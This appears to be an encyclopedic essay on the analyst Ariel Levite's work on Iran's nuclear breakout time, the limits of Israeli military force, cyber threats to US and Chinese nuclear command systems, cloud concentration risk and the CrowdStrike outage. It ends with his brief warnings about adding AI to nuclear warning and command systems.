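Levite had followed Iran more closely than any other case, and it shows why he wanted inspectors to look beyond uranium. Under a 2015 agreement with six powers, Iran limited its enrichment so that its "breakout time", the time it would need to produce enough material for one weapon, would be at least a year. The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year.

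While diplomats discussed reviving the Iran nuclear deal, Levite (2021) argued in *Can a Credible Nuclear Breakout Time With Iran Be Restored?* that returning to its original terms would not restore the one-year breakout time. That time had already fallen to about three months. Iran had learned to run more than a thousand advanced centrifuges, which enriched uranium three to five times as fast as its old ones. It would keep that knowledge even if it gave up the uranium.

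Levite proposed four remedies. Iran would stop working with uranium metal and store its advanced centrifuges in another country until 2031. It would disable or convert the plants that housed them. It would cooperate fully with the IAEA, which had caught it giving false answers. It would accept monitoring of the 2015 deal's ban on weapons design, known as Section T, which nobody had put into practice. Levite thought such monitoring could give more than a year's warning even if Iran could produce the uranium much faster.

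The plan was politically weak because it required Iran to accept tighter restrictions than in 2015 from the United States, which had just withdrawn from that year's deal. The talks failed. Levite had warned that the world might eventually have to choose between a nuclear-armed Iran and a conflict to prevent one. In October 2024 he still recommended a negotiated solution, modeled on the 2013 interim agreement. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with Iran again in February 2026.

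Less than two weeks into that second war, Levite told Calcalist that Iran still had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about 11 bombs after further enrichment. That stock contains about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, the fissile isotope, and the IAEA's rule of thumb is 25 kilograms for a first weapon. Most enrichment work comes at the lower levels, so the step from 60 to 90 percent is short. Much of the material lay in blocked tunnels at Isfahan, but he thought Iran could dig it out and move it on a small truck.

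He was more worried about what Iran's leaders would conclude from the war. Its opening attack had killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, who in Levite's view had wanted to reach the nuclear threshold but not cross it. Khamenei's son and successor, Mojtaba, might conclude that the threshold, the missiles and the threats to the region had all failed to protect Iran. Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi had fallen without nuclear weapons, while North Korea's government had survived with them. Levite conceded that outsiders knew very little about how Mojtaba thought. He could also imagine a more moderate government, a strict agreement, or American rules backed by the threat of more bombing. He preferred an agreement to taking greater military risks.

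Other experts have judged the danger and the damage differently. David Albright, an American physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, concluded after the June 2025 strikes that they had effectively destroyed Iran's enrichment program and that rebuilding it would take a long time. Levite agreed that the program as a whole had suffered badly, but said the time needed to make a few simple warheads had hardly changed. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a large program needs thousands of centrifuges, while a handful of crude bombs made from 60 percent uranium needs far fewer. Albright also warned about the uranium and centrifuges that remained.

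The political scientist Kenneth Waltz disagreed more fundamentally, arguing in 2012 that an Iranian bomb would balance Israel's and make the Middle East more stable, because countries become more cautious once they have nuclear weapons. Levite and Dalton doubt this because Iran was already using its threshold status as cover for lower-level attacks, and because Saudi leaders have said they would match an Iranian bomb.

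Iran's conduct offers some evidence against Levite's fear. By his account, Iran made no real attempt to resume enrichment between June 2025 and February 2026, probably because it expected another attack. The threat of attack could also discourage Iran from rushing to build a bomb in secret, though leaders who expect to be attacked anyway have less to lose. In July 2026 he and Dalton wrote that Iranian officials claimed to want to keep their nuclear gains and go no further, but left open whether Iran would stay at the nuclear threshold, build weapons or step back. That autumn Sam Worby and Andrew Leber, writing for Carnegie, still described the regional conflict as "simmering" and its end as yet to be negotiated.

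### The limits of force in Israeli strategy

Levite has expressed similar doubts about his own country's reliance on military solutions. In an opinion article in Haaretz on August 21, 2025, which The Trebuchet's *Worship of Force and Endless War Risks Undermining Israeli Society* summarizes, he argued that Israel was treating force as a formula for victory and assuming that its people would bear the burden of war indefinitely. He said it was winning battles in Gaza, Lebanon and Iran while neglecting the political arrangements that could make those gains last, and pointed to the peace treaties with Egypt and Jordan as better models. Egypt made peace only after several wars had failed to defeat Israel, so its treaty is hardly evidence that diplomacy works without military strength, and Levite did not claim that it was. He thought endless war threatened Israel's future more than its enemies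 did, and wanted the country to use diplomacy and military strength together.

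## From nuclear policy to cyber, cloud computing and AI

In *Adopting Nuclear Experiences to the Cyber World*, an interview with a Chinese magazine, Levite (2018) explained how nuclear specialists at Carnegie began working on cyber security. They had spent years trying to develop international rules for nuclear technology, including the exporters' code and the nuclear firewall, and gradually came to think they could use the same skills and contacts in the cyber field. He spent much of the interview on the differences between the two technologies.

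### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Nuclear and digital technology both have civilian and military uses. Hopes that nuclear power would become the world's main source of energy faded after the late 1970s, whereas civilian uses of digital technology have grown much faster than military ones. Levite thought this made rules for cyberspace harder to write but also more necessary, because whole economies now depend on computer networks.

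He saw a second similarity between nuclear and cyber weapons in how governments use them for politics. Since 1945 governments have used nuclear weapons to frighten enemies, reassure allies and impress their own citizens without detonating one in war. Levite thought they were beginning to use cyber weapons in the same way. He was also somewhat encouraged that nuclear rules had survived decades of suspicion between the countries that made them. He said that countries need some trust to make rules, but would not need rules if they trusted each other completely. He was inclined to think that something useful was possible in cyberspace too, but would not say so with full confidence.

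The comparison fails first because more actors matter in cyberspace. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could impose their wishes on much of the world when they agreed, and the NPT was one result. No pair of countries has that power over cyberspace, where some of the most important players are companies. Levite also doubted that anyone would now accept a bargain as unequal as the NPT's. Few important countries would give up cyber weapons, and few people believe that inspectors could verify such a promise, since an attack program, unlike a centrifuge plant, fits on a memory stick.

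Cyber weapons also differ in how often people use them. Many governments once feared that any serious cyber attack would be catastrophic, but more and more people had concluded that attackers could keep the effects local, temporary and reversible. Levite called such weapons "weapons of discriminate disruption", echoing his work at Stanford on selective force. He expected no catastrophic attack but a growing number of small ones, which would make traditional arms control practically impossible.

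He also rejected an IAEA for cyberspace, because an intergovernmental agency cannot by itself regulate a field that companies largely build and run. He preferred the example of ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names and gives companies and technical experts a say alongside governments. But ICANN has an easier job, since almost everyone wants domain names to work and it does not have to stop anyone from building a weapon.

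Levite had never expected much from the United Nations either, doubting that a forum with such conflicting interests could get beyond vague agreements. Its group of governmental experts on cyber security endorsed eleven voluntary norms in 2015, failed to agree on a report in 2017, and reaffirmed the norms in 2021. Those norms were about as far as he thought the group could go. He looked instead to climate policy, where some countries make progress while others stay out. That model is less promising for weapons, because a country that limits its weapons may expose itself to attack by one that refuses, a risk that cutting emissions does not carry.

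### Fourteen analogies

Levite had already spent several years on such comparisons with George Perkovich, then Carnegie's vice president for studies. In conversations with officials from seven countries, including Russia and China, they kept hearing historical analogies, some apt and some not. Their book *Understanding Cyber Conflict* (Perkovich and Levite, 2017) contains fourteen essays, each comparing cyber weapons or cyber conflict with something older, such as drones, the railways of 1914 or privateers. Four were revised from an earlier American collection, and the editors commissioned the other ten.

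They looked for the point at which each analogy stops working. They had seen politicians skip this step. Lyndon Johnson justified the war in Vietnam by recalling the appeasement of Hitler at Munich, and in 2015 opponents of the Iran nuclear deal cited Munich while its supporters cited the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

In the chapter on "pre-delegation", for example, the political scientist Peter Feaver and the cyber security researcher Kenneth Geers asked whether the people who defend computer networks need permission in advance to strike back. President Eisenhower gave American commanders such permission to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies, since a Soviet attack might kill him or cut his communications before he could give an order. Cyber attacks also come fast and without warning, and only a few specialists know how to respond.

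The differences matter more. In *Conclusions*, the book's final chapter, Perkovich and Levite write that Feaver and Geers found purely defensive measures can stop most cyber attacks, but not most nuclear missiles. A cyber attack is also unlikely to destroy a country's ability to respond later. Tracing and disabling a hostile network takes sustained work, so there is usually time to get a court order or a political decision. Feaver and Geers still thought advance permission could be useful for some operations, within the laws of war.

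Perkovich and Levite concluded that cyber weapons are more tempting and more usable than other means of coercion. They are cheap, work at any distance, put no operator at risk and are hard to trace. But making them dependable is difficult. The target's owner may close the vulnerability with a routine software update, and malware can spread further than intended or give the victim a weapon to copy. A government that reveals a cyber weapon to threaten an enemy also helps that enemy prepare a defense, a problem that does not arise with nuclear threats. Perkovich and Levite found cyber weapons closer to biological weapons than to nuclear ones in their low visibility and uncertain effects.

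They did not decide whether cyber weapons make war more or less likely. A government might attack more readily because it expects little damage, or it might use a cyber attack instead of bombing and so keep a crisis from growing. They noted that even the most capable states had held back from their most destructive options, and listed possible reasons, including fear of retaliation and reluctance to lose access useful for spying. They did not rank these reasons or make policy recommendations, saying that the field was changing too fast. This was prudent, but it leaves policymakers with many considerations and little help in choosing between them.

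Reviewers found the book useful but had reservations. Hughes and Shaffer (2018), in *Cyber War and Lessons from History in the Digital Age*, expected some historians to object to using very different past technologies to explain the present, and specialists to quibble with generalizations about Britain in the First World War. In *Understanding Cyber Conflict*, a Strategic Studies Quarterly review with the same title as the book, US Air Force officer Mark Peters wrote that none of the four analogies for cyber weapons was unique to the book. He recommended it more to beginners and intermediate readers than to the senior strategists it was meant for.

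### How spying on nuclear forces could start a war

Perkovich and Levite then turned to the danger that hackers might enter a country's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors and networks through which leaders receive warning and control nuclear forces. From 2017 Carnegie studied this danger with the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Perkovich, Levite and colleagues, 2021) presented the results in English and Chinese. Four of its seven authors came from the Chinese team, including Li Bin, who had also worked on the firewall. The study used only public information so that officials with access to secrets could discuss it openly.

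If American and Chinese forces were confronting each other over Taiwan, American hackers might enter a Chinese military network to find out whether China was preparing its nuclear missiles. They might only want reassurance that it was not, but the access that let them read the system could also let them disable it.

The Chinese technicians who discover the intrusion cannot tell its purpose and may not know who is responsible. Investigations take time and are often inconclusive. China's leaders have reasons to assume the worst, since the United States has far more nuclear weapons and has never agreed to base the relationship on mutual vulnerability, the idea that neither side can escape the other's retaliation. Fearing that they are about to lose control of their missiles, they might raise the alert level or authorize local commanders to launch if communications fail. If the United States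 detects these precautions, it may mistake them for preparations to attack. Both governments then have a reason to strike first, although neither wanted a nuclear war and the hackers damaged nothing.

The same thing could happen with the roles reversed. Chinese experts tend to think their country is the weaker cyber power and that the U.S. government knows China could not disarm the United States. They may therefore underestimate how much Chinese spying would alarm Americans.

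An attack on conventional forces could have a similar result. China may already use one command system for its conventional and nuclear missiles, so an attempt to stop the conventional ones could look like an attempt to disarm China. The Pentagon plans to link the sensors and communications of all its services in a network that officials have described as "intertwined" with NC3. Escalation might not even require a cyber attack, because in a tense moment an ordinary malfunction could be mistaken for one.

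In *How Cyber Ops Increase the Risk of Accidental Nuclear War* (2021), an article for Defense One, Perkovich and Levite named five factors that make this danger worse:

- Both countries keep their nuclear forces, and especially their command systems, secret.
- It is difficult or impossible to tell whether an intruder is gathering intelligence or preparing an attack.
- Parts of each command system serve both conventional and nuclear forces.
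- Malware can spread to places its makers did not intend and do unexpected harm.
- Cyber operators and nuclear officers rarely work together, so the operators may not understand how their actions look to the other side's nuclear commanders.

There is little direct evidence about how likely such an escalation is, because no known crisis has followed this course. Perkovich and Levite observed in 2017 that governments had so far treated cyber spying as normal. The United States did not respond with military force when it found that China had stolen huge quantities of government personnel data. But that theft took place in peacetime and did not involve nuclear command.

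The theory is also unsettled. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026), the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider finds contradictory assumptions throughout the literature. Uncertainty about hidden weaknesses might push a leader to use nuclear weapons early, or it might make everyone more careful. Links between the two sides' systems could stabilize a crisis or provide another route to accidental war. Both possibilities appear in Levite's work, since he and Perkovich had listed uncertainty about effects among the reasons for restraint.

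### What restraint would require

The proposals a government can carry out alone need the least trust. Perkovich and Levite wanted senior political leaders to supervise any operation that enters highly sensitive systems. Leaders should assume that the other side will eventually discover the operation, and ask how they would react in its place. Independent "red teams", which look for flaws in a plan, should assess the risks, because the people who propose an operation are poor judges of it. The joint paper adds technical, legal and intelligence reviews, and backup communications and power supplies that would give leaders less reason to panic. A government could do all this in secret, but that would not make its rival less afraid, because the rival would not know about it.

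Perkovich and colleagues also considered having two governments promise to stay out of the core of each other's NC3. The governments could agree on a general description of what is off limits, or each could give the other a list. If neither wanted to reveal that much, a country that found an intruder could notify the suspected culprit and expect it to withdraw.

The Chinese participants generally welcomed the idea, but most of the American experts thought it inadvisable or impractical. They assumed that China would start any war, and did not want to give up a means of limiting its ability to escalate. They also doubted that China would keep such a promise. Lu Chuanying, one of the Chinese authors, told the South China Morning Post that a legal ban would be the best solution but very hard to reach, and hard to verify because intruders are difficult to trace.

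The two groups reversed positions on outside hackers. Americans favored a commitment by each government to control groups acting under its direction or from its territory, while Chinese experts doubted that this was feasible in the political climate of the time. The authors also suggested that only the leaders who can order the use of nuclear weapons should be able to order a cyber attack on an NC3 system, and that the two countries might agree not to target early-warning satellites. A practical advantage of the satellite agreement is that neither side would have to reveal where its NC3 begins and ends.

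American and Chinese officials also disagreed about how talks should begin. The Americans wanted China to build trust by acknowledging its offensive cyber weapons and discussing specific problems. Chinese officials wanted trust to be established first, and regarded questions about their capabilities as another form of spying. Twenty-five years earlier, Levite had seen the Middle East arms control talks stall over a similar dispute about what should come first.

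### Cloud computing and concentration risk

Levite's next subject was cloud computing, in which customers rent storage, processing power and software from a provider instead of running their own machines. Levite, Pellerano and colleagues (2022) examined how to govern it in a first Carnegie project. In *Cloud Reassurance Project*, an interim report from a second project, Levite and his project colleague John Pendleton (2023) warned that dependence on the same technologies and providers could create systemic risk. The Carnegie Endowment's *Cloud Reassurance Project* page lists participants from Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud, and from Munich Re and Swiss Re, which insure other insurers.

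The final report, *Cloud Reassurance* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky 2024), came out in January 2024. It chiefly covered concentration risk, the danger that one failure spreads widely because many users depend on a few providers. Three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, had about two-thirds of the world cloud market. Bob Kolasky had managed risks to critical infrastructure for the US government.

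Moving to the cloud can make each customer safer but the worst case worse. If a hundred companies run their own servers, each with a one in ten chance of a serious failure every year, about ten fail in a typical year, and it is almost impossible for all to fail together. If they all move to one provider with a one in fifty chance of failure each year, the average falls to two failures a year, but about once in fifty years all hundred fail at once. An insurer can easily cover ten separate losses but may not survive a hundred at the same time. The reinsurers in the project could not say whether the actual shift to the cloud had raised or lowered total risk, because they lacked the data.

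Pendleton and colleagues distinguished the resilience *of* the cloud, which is the provider's job, from resilience *in* the cloud, which depends on how customers use it. A hospital that keeps its records in only one data center may lose them all even if the provider's data centers work well as a whole. Under their four-part framework, providers would make public commitments on security and resilience. They would strengthen their own systems and share their contingency plans. They would work with customers and insurers on a common scale for measuring how well a customer could cope with an outage. Providers would also take part in exercises modeled on the stress tests that regulators imposed on large banks after the 2008 financial crisis.

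The project's difficulties show why outsiders wanted more information. The group tried to model the cost of an outage, but the providers struggled to say, without revealing business secrets, how many users a failure would affect. The group also planned an exercise but never held it. Cloud customers did not take part in the study, and most of the recommendations relied on the goodwill of the companies being studied, as the reactor exporters' code had relied on the exporters'.

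Six months later, on July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to software that protects Windows computers. It crashed 8.5 million of them, less than one percent of all Windows machines by Microsoft's estimate, but they included computers at airlines, banks and hospitals. The update had spread automatically, but repairs often meant visiting each computer. In *Our Lives Depend on the Cloud. Now What?*, published in Just Security that August, Levite and his co-authors put the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies at $5.4 billion. They called the outage "both predictable and predicted", because their report had warned that a technical or human error could set off a cascade of failures.

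That is a fair claim about the general danger, but CrowdStrike was not one of the three big cloud providers, and their data centers did not cause the outage. The outage is better evidence about the risk of relying on the same software than about the market share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It seems to have made Levite and his co-authors less patient with voluntary measures. In January they had preferred market solutions to restrictive regulation. In August they still hoped that companies would volunteer for exercises and greater openness, but said governments should consider mandates if companies did not.

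### What he has written about AI

As far as the record shows, Levite came to AI through his work on cyber security and cloud resilience. None of the ten latest pieces on his Carnegie Endowment profile, dated February to December 2024, is about AI itself, and his two 2026 papers with Toby Dalton are about nuclear energy and the nuclear threshold. His known remarks on AI are short passages in co-written works.

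The earliest comments on AI are in the 2017 book, where Perkovich and Levite expected computer systems to become harder to attack as they became more automated and intelligent. They compared attacking such systems to hitting mobile missiles. They noted that governments were trying to build AI into autonomous fighting systems, including in cyberspace, while most were still working out who could authorize a cyber operation.

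In the joint paper with the Chinese experts, Perkovich and colleagues warned that adding AI to warning and command systems "without great care" could increase the risk of mistaken or unintended escalation. AI could make already complicated systems harder for operators to understand, and make it more likely that someone would mistake a malfunction for an attack. They wrote that cyber threats could also speed up the adoption of AI, since a government that lost confidence in its command system might turn to AI for analysis and decisions. They cited "Dead Hand" as an example of how a safeguard can add to the danger. Moscow developed the system during the Cold War to launch nuclear weapons automatically in extreme circumstances. They wanted Washington and Beijing to discuss such technologies in any future talks on strategic stability.

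In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's AI center, cites this as a sign of growing international consensus. Most of the dangers in the 2021 paper would remain under the agreement, because a human leader in full control can still act on a false warning.

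Levite's work on cloud computing treats AI as another reason to worry about reliance on a few providers. Large language models need enormous computing power, which cloud companies supply, so a business that comes to rely on AI usually relies more on the cloud as well. The January 2024 report called AI and cloud services "already interwoven", a phrase Levite and his co-authors repeated after the CrowdStrike outage. They warned about the computing infrastructure that AI depends on and did not discuss how AI systems might behave.
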